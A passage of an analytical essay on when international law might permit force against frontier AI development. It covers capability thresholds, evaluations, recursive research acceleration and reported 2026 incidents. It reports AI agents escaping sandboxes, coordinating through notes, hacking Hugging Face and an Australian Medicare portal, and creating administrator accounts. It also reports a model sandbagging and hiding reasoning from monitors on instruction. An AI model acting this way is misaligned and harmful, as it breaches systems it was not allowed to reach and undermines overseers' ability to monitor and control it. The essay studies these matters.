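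Which of them is right probably depends on the type of harm. Delay can reduce a military lead, at least if the state behind keeps working while the leader repairs its equipment. It does little to prevent a loss of control unless someone uses the extra months to make the system safer, and an attack would give the developer a reason to hurry instead.

### Fleet or keel

The Japanese fleet that sailed for Pearl Harbor in November 1941 had aircraft, a target and orders to attack, although Tokyo could still have recalled it. Lawyers who accept interceptive self-defence can argue that the United States could lawfully have struck it at sea. A company that begins pre-training a general model has no target or orders, and does not yet have a weapon. Its position is much closer to that of a shipyard laying a keel, except that the company does not yet know whether what it is building will be dangerous.

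On the time-of-attack reading, a strike at the start of a seven-month training run would come far too early, because even a government that planned to use the model against a neighbour on the day training ended would still be months from attacking.

The last-opportunity reading does not help much, because an outsider rarely loses its chance to act when a run starts. An outsider who could interrupt the run on its first day could usually do so on its hundredth with much the same effect, as long as no copy had left the developer's control. A plan to move the work out of reach could set a deadline for acting, but the outsider would still have to show that its rival was committed to an attack.

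The start of a training run could be a good reason for a state to begin gathering intelligence, opening talks and drawing up plans, none of which requires proof of an imminent attack. A state that needs eight months to prepare might object that it cannot wait for better evidence about a seven-month run, but these steps would shorten its response time later without anyone using force.

The comparison with a keel is limited because a developer can use a partly trained model, unlike a half-built ship. Reinforcement learning often begins with a model that people already use, so it is more like refitting a ship in service, which may take much less time than building one. An outsider who counted on seven months' notice from the first day of pre-training would get far less if the dangerous ability came from a short round of further training.

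## Dangerous capabilities that appear during training

The start of a training run reveals little about what the finished model will be able to do. Tests during training reveal much more, and their results can be dated. Once a developer finds that an unfinished model can break into well-defended networks, the evidence of danger no longer rests on estimates of chips and electricity, and a foreign state might treat the date of that finding as the point when its time to act begins to run out. But the developer runs the tests, usually in private, and a test can only detect an ability that the model already has.

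### The thresholds developers have named

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical during development, the company must also have safeguards in place for that development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

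The levels apply to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to do AI research. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Critical means that it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human help. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws that a system's makers do not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

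Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also name thresholds, and both cover biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, so a "critical" finding at Google DeepMind may not match one at OpenAI. The companies also cannot easily compare their practice. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complained that it often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

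### How tests lead to a finding

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and staff can test these while the run continues. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes evaluating its models on isolated computers during research, before employees use them for practical work, and before release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In September, the company had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

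A finding usually rests on several tests and considerable judgment. To decide whether GPT-6 Astra reached High in biology, OpenAI gave it four sets of laboratory questions and compared its scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance. On one set, about troubleshooting virology experiments, 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI set the threshold at 31 per cent, roughly what the top fifth of them achieved, and Astra scored 55.8 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the threshold on three of the four sets, and that the company treats it as High as a precaution, because studies in real laboratories might still change the conclusion.

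The threshold for Critical is less certain. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, including one in which the model had to predict how easily bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. Astra did not meet the threshold on any of them. OpenAI based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledges that they were difficult to set. A different panel might have led to different thresholds, although Astra's score of 0.45 on the coronavirus test was far below the required 0.75.

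Astra's results also show that abilities grow unevenly. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges run by Irregular, an AI security company, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On a test of designing the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. A government that knew only the size of Astra's training run could not have inferred that the model would improve so much at hacking and not at this biology task.

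### Why a score can be too low

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question gets no credit for knowing the answer. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper estimate of what the model knows.

| Test for the High level in biology | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
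|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed two tests instead of three. For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used versions of the model without the usual training to refuse.

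The result of an evaluation also depends on how long the model is given. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, and needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. An evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what the model could do with better instructions, more time or further training.

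Further training and new tools can also make a model more capable after testing. Abecassis, in the MIRI paper on deterrence, notes that developers cannot entirely foresee these gains early on, and have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model that tests below a threshold in March may therefore cross it by June without a new pre-training run, and a government relying on the March result would not know.

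A model that recognised a test could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it did so and its monitors did not detect it. Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which the monitors read. These results suggest that a developer may become less able to monitor its own model as the model improves. They are not evidence that Astra concealed anything in its real evaluations, because OpenAI had told it to evade the monitors in most of these experiments.

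Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled one from the following year, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than Sol.

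Even skilled testers with access to the same model can disagree about whether it can defeat *hardened* (well-protected) systems, which the Critical definition depends on. OpenAI's staff watched Astra do this to a browser and an operating system. Irregular found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases with Astra's help, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A government with only Irregular's report might reasonably have concluded that Astra did not meet the Critical definition.

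### Astra in August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI gave its first public warning about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the first public warning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | |
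| 7 August | Published that conclusion and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | 0 |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | 21 |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, starting with a limited set of organisations | 27 |

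The public therefore had 27 days between the first warning and the first release, but anyone who waited for OpenAI to confirm the warning had only two days. OpenAI's confirmation came 25 days after the warning, even though it had the model, its own security experts and as much computing power as it chose to spend on the question. A foreign government trying to confirm the finding independently would have had none of these, so it would probably have taken longer. If a government began work on 7 August and needed 30 days, as the neighbour did in the invented case, it would have been ready to act on 6 September, three days after the release.

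An earlier, vaguer signal came in February, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, about seven months before it declared Astra Critical. A government following these announcements could have expected a Critical model at some point and begun to prepare, but it could not have known which model would be first.

The 27-day interval measures how long outsiders had before customers could use Astra. This is useful to a bank that needs to fix its software, but neither end of the interval marks a closing point. When the interval began, Astra already existed, so it was too late for outsiders to stop OpenAI from creating it. When it ended, the last chance to prevent an attack had not passed, because OpenAI still controlled the weights and could refuse requests or withdraw the service. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

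### What the developer, its government and a foreign state knew

OpenAI knew about Astra's ability at most a few days before anyone else, because it published within a day of reaching its conclusion. Tests in early August revealed the ability, but OpenAI did not know when during training Astra had acquired it. The lead could easily have been months if the company had tested later or said nothing.

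The American government was better placed than any other to learn more. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. A government can also question, regulate or sue a company on its own territory, whether or not an armed attack is imminent. California sued OpenAI in November over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then announced agreements letting four outside organisations examine its internal models, including some unreleased ones. One of the four, METR, would study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. These arrangements would let a few more people see a dangerous ability early, but they began after Astra's release, and none of the four organisations reports to a foreign government.

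A foreign state without spies inside OpenAI knew what the company published. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, issued *Preparing for Impact* (2026) on 4 September, three days after OpenAI's declaration and a day after the release began. It relayed OpenAI's classification and urged organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven cyberattacks. Thai officials could have read the August announcement when it appeared, but their public notice relied on the company's account, as did much of the press coverage. In describing what Astra could do, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted an OpenAI vice-president who had just briefed reporters.

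Defence analyst Iskander Rehman calls the wider problem *threshold observability*. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he questions strategists' common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival builds superintelligence, because he thinks neither side is likely to have good enough intelligence. He cites the surprise over Sputnik in 1957 and, recently, over DeepSeek. He also describes how the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion, but some senior officials refused to believe the result until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and thinks people may accept only gradually that a superintelligent system exists.

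OpenAI's disclosure let the public know that Astra had crossed its cyber threshold, which seems to count against Rehman. But he is writing about a rival's move to superintelligence, which has no agreed test, while OpenAI had defined its threshold in advance. More importantly, the public learned about Astra because OpenAI chose to disclose it, whereas the filters worked without Soviet cooperation. A secret military laboratory would have strong reasons to keep such a result secret.

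Indirect signs would not have helped much, because satellite images could not show why a company had paused training. An outsider who noticed that some of OpenAI's computers were idle in August might have guessed that the company had found something alarming. That would have been partly right, because OpenAI attributed its training pause to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. But when Anthropic delayed pre-training of new models by six weeks, it said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

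OpenAI has proposed a common measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has published its own results over time. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the figures, which come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements matter for a task like the 29-hour attack on the browser.

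### What a foreign government could have done in 27 days

The most useful response was defensive. A government could have told banks, hospitals and power companies to install security updates faster, disconnect equipment that did not need to be online, and watch for unusual activity. It could have asked the US government or OpenAI for test results. It could also have requested access to Astra for its own defenders, since OpenAI planned to give more defenders the advanced abilities after the first testers. OpenAI was reporting the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers, so some of the danger was shrinking as they fixed them. None of these steps requires a legal justification, and a government could have started all of them on 7 August.

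Sabotage would have been less useful. Corrupting the training data would have come too late to remove an ability from checkpoints that OpenAI had already tested. OpenAI was also tightening access to those checkpoints and encrypting them, so it was strengthening its defences in the weeks when a foreign service had most reason to interfere.

An airstrike would have had to destroy every copy of the model to remove it. The attacker would have needed to find the copies, show that peaceful means had failed, and accept war with a nuclear power, all within 27 days. Destroying some of the computers that ran Astra would only have slowed its use. A partial strike might have delayed the release, but OpenAI was delaying parts of Astra's development and release anyway, and a foreign government could have asked for a longer delay before attacking.

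### What a threshold proves in law

Crossing a threshold shows that a model can do something, but not that anyone intends to use it for that purpose, let alone that someone has planned an attack. In the timing device, 7 August is therefore not S (the first specific sign of a coming attack), and L (the first day on which the facts satisfy the legal test) never arrives on either reading. The United States objected to the Osirak raid on the ground that capacity alone does not justify force, and the same objection now applies to force against an American company.

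A foreign government's strongest argument under the factors Bethlehem listed would have been the scale of a possible attack, which it could have supported with OpenAI's own worst-case scenarios for Astra. These include malicious code that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. The government could also have argued that the nature of the threat favoured early action, because a cyberattack may give no visible warning. It could not have argued that the threat was immediate, because it could not have identified a specific attack.

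Probability is just as difficult, because the Critical level measures what a model can do when someone asks it to attack. OpenAI separately tested whether its models would attack without being asked, by giving them very hard hacking tasks in which breaking into the surrounding security systems was a tempting shortcut. Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, tried to break into those systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, and later warned that an absence of failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere. Even so, a government worried about an AI system acting on its own would have been more concerned about the wrong model if it had ranked the two by threshold alone.

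The same point applies to the factor concerning a pattern of armed activity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and ITPro reports that later admissions in the industry included the hacking of an Australian government website. These real intrusions are better evidence than a test score, but they were not armed attacks, nobody ordered them, and Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. They would support a demand for an explanation and perhaps for compensation.

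The last factor, whether there will be a later and less harmful chance to act, counts most clearly against force, because OpenAI could still restrict or withdraw Astra and the American government could still press the company to do so.

OpenAI's announcement also makes a hostile purpose harder to infer. An attacker who planned to use secret software flaws would not tell its targets that it could find them, report the flaws to people who can fix them, or limit its own customers' access. OpenAI did all three and also delayed its own work. Commercial motives may have played a part, since a warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it, but that would not be a motive for attacking anyone.

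A suspicious rival could more plausibly reply that the company's good intentions do not bind its government, which might obtain a version of the model without restrictions. OpenAI itself links its work to national security and says that states have a growing stake in powerful systems. The rival can fairly say that publishing the result proves little about what American military or intelligence agencies will do with the model. But this argument only removes a reason for trust. To show that an attack is coming, the rival would still need evidence about those agencies, such as an order or a plan, which a company's safety report is unlikely to contain.

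Treating such reports as grounds for force would also make them rarer. If a foreign state threatened to attack whenever a company declared a model Critical, the company could avoid the threat by testing less often, setting the threshold higher or keeping the result secret. Foreign governments would then lose the 27 days they had with Astra. Threatened states bury their enrichment plants for a similar reason, but a company can hide a test result with almost no effort.

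A threshold would matter more if other evidence had already shown hostile intent. Suppose a government at odds with its neighbour runs its own AI laboratory, and intercepted orders show that its army will attack the neighbour's power grid as soon as a model can defeat the grid's defences. A leaked report that the latest model can do so would supply the missing proof that the army has the means to attack. The neighbour would also have a strong case on the time-of-attack reading, because the orders make the test result the signal to begin. It might then have only hours to act, and it would have learned of the danger through a leak, with no public warning and no developer willing to delay.

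## Use inside the developer before release

A developer can use a model before releasing it. Once an unfinished version works well enough, staff can give it programming jobs, let it run experiments and connect it to the company's networks without telling anyone outside. A government that waits for release may therefore wait too long, because an unreleased model can break into other people's computers or speed up work on its successor.

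An unreleased model carried out most of the attack when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Models inside a company often run with fewer restraints than the public versions. OpenAI switches off some safeguards when it tests hacking ability, to find out the most a model can do. After the break-in, it found that its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around them could drop more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. An unreleased model can therefore be more dangerous than the same model after release, although fewer people can misuse it. It is also closer to systems worth attacking. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of some of the company's own research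 systems, and staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

All this happened during tests and training, not while staff were using a model for everyday work. The difference hardly matters to an outsider, because in both cases a capable model has tools and access to a network that may be less closed than its owners think.

### Intelligence recursion and its speed

The proponents of MAIM worry most about intelligence recursion, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would equal the labour of a million researchers working without pause. Their example of the result is only a tenfold speed-up. This caution is reasonable because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and copying the AI system does not add chips.

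Even a tenfold speed-up alarms them. They think today's safeguards are too unreliable for the first step of a recursion and that nobody could rehearse the later steps without risking disaster. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that rivals treat recursion, in which AI systems automate AI research, as a red line. Abecassis, writing for MIRI in April 2025, objected that a state which waits until automated researchers are at work is reacting about as late as it can. Companies already use AI to write software, and few people object. He thinks the distance from that accepted use to something decisive, such as a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, could be very short. A state could draw its line earlier, at the abilities that would make recursion possible, but that line would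 also catch ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September. They understood Abecassis to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks, and answered that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. But they also write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage, or lose control, "only shortly after" it begins research at machine speed. Both statements can be true only if most of that time passes before research reaches machine speed, when a rival would see little more than a company whose programmers work quickly. As a fallback, they suggest that states could use inspections to support earlier red lines if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as one.

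Suppose the first new generation of AI systems takes *d* days to build, and each later generation takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time its predecessor took. If *q* is less than 1, all the generations together take *d*/(1 − *q*) days, so a small change in *q* can lengthen the total from weeks to years. The figures below are invented.

| First generation takes | Each later generation takes | All generations together take |
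|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 90% of the time of the one before | 1,800 days, or about five years |
| 180 days | 50% of the time of the one before | 360 days |
| 14 days | 50% of the time of the one before | 28 days |

The formula fits infinitely many generations into a finite time, which is impossible in practice because every training run needs some minimum time on a limited number of chips. It still gives a rough idea of when most of the acceleration would be over. If *q* is 1 or more, there is no acceleration. Each model still helps to build the next, but the added difficulty of building the next one equals or exceeds that help.

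A government that needs 30 days to respond would have years to spare in the five-year case. In the 360-day case, the third generation is finished on day 315. A government that recognised the pattern then would have 45 days left, but one that waited for the fourth generation would have about 22, which is too few. In the 28-day case, the government would be too late even if it noticed on the first day.

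Nobody outside the company can observe *q*, and the company could estimate it only after building several generations. Recursion may also have no first day, since a company that automates its research gradually could move from assisted research to recursion without anyone inside deciding to start it.

### What the leader would gain

Rival states care about recursion because the winner might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Delaney defines as unrivalled dominance on the world stage, with competitors greatly outmatched militarily. A country that built superintelligence a week before its rival would not automatically dominate, because the size of the lead matters. The lead could grow if one side automated AI research first, then used its head start to interfere with the other's projects and build up its own industry and armed forces.

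According to Delaney, if the leader pulls ahead very fast, its rival may not notice in time, but if it pulls ahead slowly, the rival may keep up, leaving no decisive advantage to prevent. At an intermediate pace, over months to years, he thinks China would probably have time to notice an American lead and respond. An unexpected breakthrough could still surprise China, though it would depart from the fairly steady progress so far.

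Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that any lead would be decisive. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, where a cyberattack cannot easily reach them. Delaney considers a more speculative attack, in which tiny drones set off explosions to block missile launchers, but expects it to miss enough launchers to leave potentially dozens of warheads for retaliation. A rival could also steal the leader's model weights late in the process and catch up, although it might lack the chips to make full use of them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would let one country leap ahead even from so small a gap, which is true if the speed-up is large but doubtful otherwise.

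Delaney nonetheless estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. This is an estimate of what Beijing would fear, not of what Washington would do, though the fear may be enough to make Beijing act. He distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state achieve its aims at negligible cost. A country with only a decisive advantage could win a war and still lose cities, so it might prefer to trade. A state that gained the advantage would therefore still have to decide whether to attack, even if its rival could no longer do anything about it.

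### How much of the research AI systems do

Published measures show AI-assisted research getting faster. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). That figure is for August, and Anthropic put the February figure below 1 per cent. But people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Also in September, OpenAI claimed to have reached its "automated research intern" milestone, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people direct it and set the priorities.

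Better evidence comes from METR, which Anthropic invited to study its internal data and interview its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

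Staff gave much higher figures, with some saying in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If they are right about their own tasks, most of that gain does not reach the finished model, as one would expect when both people and programs are waiting for experiments.

METR concluded that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. This is therefore not recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, and a rate of 1.9 is well short of the tenfold speed-up in their example. METR cautioned that the estimate may be too high, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast. It also cautioned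 that the estimate will soon be too low if automation spreads to more of the research.

A foreign government would learn about such a change late. METR began its work on 12 August and published on 5 November, about a year after the acceleration it measured had begun. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. This reason is sensible and would apply to any developer approaching a recursion.

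### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

Outsiders see little evidence of a company's research speed, but a break-in by an unreleased model happens on someone else's computers. The 2026 incidents therefore give a rough measure of how long outsiders take to learn what such a model has done.

The Hugging Face case has the most detailed record. In mid-May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store inside the company. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, staff took the store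 offline, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents soon found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had noticed the intrusion earlier that week and knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a new alarm led OpenAI's staff to start tracing the agents, and on 20 July they found that credentials the agents had collected matched those Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

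Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, but it could have left others out.

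The Australian case took much longer to surface. An internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it was reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face incident.

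OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, using a public address for security tips. Staff checked that address once a day, so they read the message on 11 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September and the public on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and promised to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

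Anthropic found its own cases after reading OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began searching its records on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The earliest breach was in April. Two of the organisations had not noticed the breaches, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third when it published on 30 July.

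| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's earliest breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June | April |
| Developer linked it to its own model | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Victim knew of the intrusion | By 16 July | 11 September | 27 July at the earliest |
| Public knew whose model it was | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| Days from intrusion to the developer's discovery | 9 | At most 54 | 85 to 114 |
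| Days from intrusion to the victim's discovery | At most 5 | 84 | 88 or more |

Only Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed its breach itself. It used AI tools to detect and study the attack. The attack led the developers to review old records, where they found the other breaches.

### What the delays imply for warning

None of these incidents gave outsiders a specific sign (S in the timing device) before the intrusion began. OpenAI had its first internal sign on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it had told a government that day and the government had needed 30 days to respond, the government would have been ready on 25 June, 16 days before the break-in. But in May OpenAI's staff saw only a group of agents swapping notes and reaching websites they were not supposed to reach. This did not point to an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents did not collect the main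 batch of stolen credentials until 10 July.

The Australian documents also give some idea of R, the response time. Services Australia took four days from reading the email to confirm that the flaw existed, and the news took another four to reach the prime minister's office. Officials marked the incident as "low" impact and would have moved faster on a serious one. But the developer had admitted what happened and offered supporting evidence. A government trying to confirm a secret recursion in a hostile country would have neither, so allowing 30 days does not look excessive.

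Officials also had reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without Australia's consent. A government that has just learned of a weakness in its own systems may want time to fix it, but other states with the same weakness stay uninformed in the meantime.

The incidents are poor evidence about a catastrophe because the damage was small. The agents took credentials, some private code and a limited amount of data, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. People would notice within seconds if an attack cut off a city's electricity. The delays in the table measure how long a quiet intrusion can last, so they are a good comparison for an AI system that copies itself or prepares an attack, but not for the attack itself.

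The figures could overstate how long the same breach would go unnoticed now, because both companies have tightened their monitoring. But the table contains only incidents that somebody found, so the figures could also be too low. Any incidents still undetected have already lasted longer. A model that tried to avoid notice would also be harder to find than the models in the table, most of which did not try.

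### Whose attack it was

For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public knew that an AI system had attacked an American company but not whose system it was. Hugging Face had not determined which language model the agents used, or whether the attackers were using a commercial service or a freely available model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

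Attribution came from comparing two sets of records. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its own investigation. Hugging Face might have followed that clue to OpenAI without help. In the Australian case, officials had not noticed an intrusion and learned who was responsible only because the culprit wrote to them. A developer in a hostile country might not report an intrusion, and its government might order it not to.

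Identifying the company whose model was responsible does not settle whether a state was also responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a private company's conduct usually counts as its state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that the American government directed OpenAI's tests. The case for treating this accident as an attack by the United States is therefore very weak.

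A government laboratory would be a harder case. A state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their orders, and a victim could argue that the same principle covers the state's AI agents. No court has ruled on this. Even if the argument succeeded, it would establish only that the state was responsible for the intrusion, not that the intrusion was an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserved that term in 1986 for the gravest uses of force, and reading files on a statistics server falls far short of that. In Wilmshurst's view, an armed attack must also be intentional.

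States do have a duty not to knowingly let people use their territory to harm other states, as the same court recognised in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. The duty covers only what a state knows about, and the American government could hardly have stopped a break-in that OpenAI itself had not recognised. Once a government does know, a victim can demand that it investigate, regulate or pay. The United States and some other countries also claim a right to use force against armed groups in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many states reject that claim, and it would be very hard to extend to a company within reach of police, courts and regulators.

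Australia's conduct fits this analysis. It opened an investigation, complained to OpenAI's chief executive and began to consider new legislation. Australia is one of the few governments to have endorsed the last-opportunity reading in detail, yet according to accounts of the breach, it treated the matter as one for the company to answer. This is only modest evidence of what states think the law is, because the intrusion did little harm and came from an ally.

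### Recursion under the two readings

Recursive self-improvement is more serious than a break-in, but it does not meet the time-of-attack reading of imminence. A company that automates its research has not chosen a victim or a date, so a foreign state has no expected attack to measure from. If the fear is loss of control, there may never be a date, because nobody would be planning an attack.

The last-opportunity reading of imminence gives a foreign state a better argument at this stage than at any earlier one. The start of a training run rarely ends an outsider's chance to act, but recursive self-improvement could end it at the point when the leader can no longer be resisted or the system can no longer be shut down. A state could also argue, more justifiably than Israel could about a reactor, that nobody knows exactly when that point will come and that it may come early.

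A state would still have to show that someone was committed to attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja try to meet this requirement by arguing that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. They add that norms will adapt as officials grasp the stakes, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how governments will come to think, but this is still a prediction, and existing law does not treat the pursuit of superiority as an armed attack. They also argue that a rival which hardens its project and ignores every demand for talks will have confirmed its belligerent intentions. This would look worse, but a government that feared sabotage would behave the same way whether or not it meant to attack anyone.

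Companies also discuss automated research openly. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman on what it would mean to do a decade's research in a year, or a month, and say that most leading AI companies plan for a recursion. Such statements are good evidence that a company intends to automate its research. They don't prove that it plans an attack, because the same reasoning would prove a plan to attack every country, including the company's own allies and customers.

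The case changes if a state has separate evidence of hostile orders. On day 100 of the 360-day loop in the table, for example, a neighbour might read an intercepted order to disarm its nuclear forces as soon as the AI systems have designed the means. If it is ready to act by day 130, it could argue for force well before day 360 on the last-opportunity reading, because its rival is committed and the closing point is approaching. It would still have to explain why it could not wait and negotiate for another few months.

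On the time-of-attack reading, it would have to wait until the attack was close, and the acceleration makes that wait dangerous. By day 270, three-quarters of the way through, the developer has completed only two generations. It completes the third on day 315, the fourth on about day 337, and the rest in little more than three weeks after that. Evidence that the weapon was nearly ready would therefore appear at most a few weeks before the weapon was finished.

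## Release, theft and escape of a model

Release is the easiest stage for outsiders to notice, because the developer announces it and wants people to try the product. A foreign government that missed the training run and the internal tests can open an account and query the model. But release usually comes last, after the company has used the model internally for weeks or months. Whether waiting for release is too late depends on how the model gets out.

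| How the model gets out | Can the developer undo it? | Closing point for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use it on the developer's servers | Yes, by blocking users or withdrawing the model | Release does not set one |
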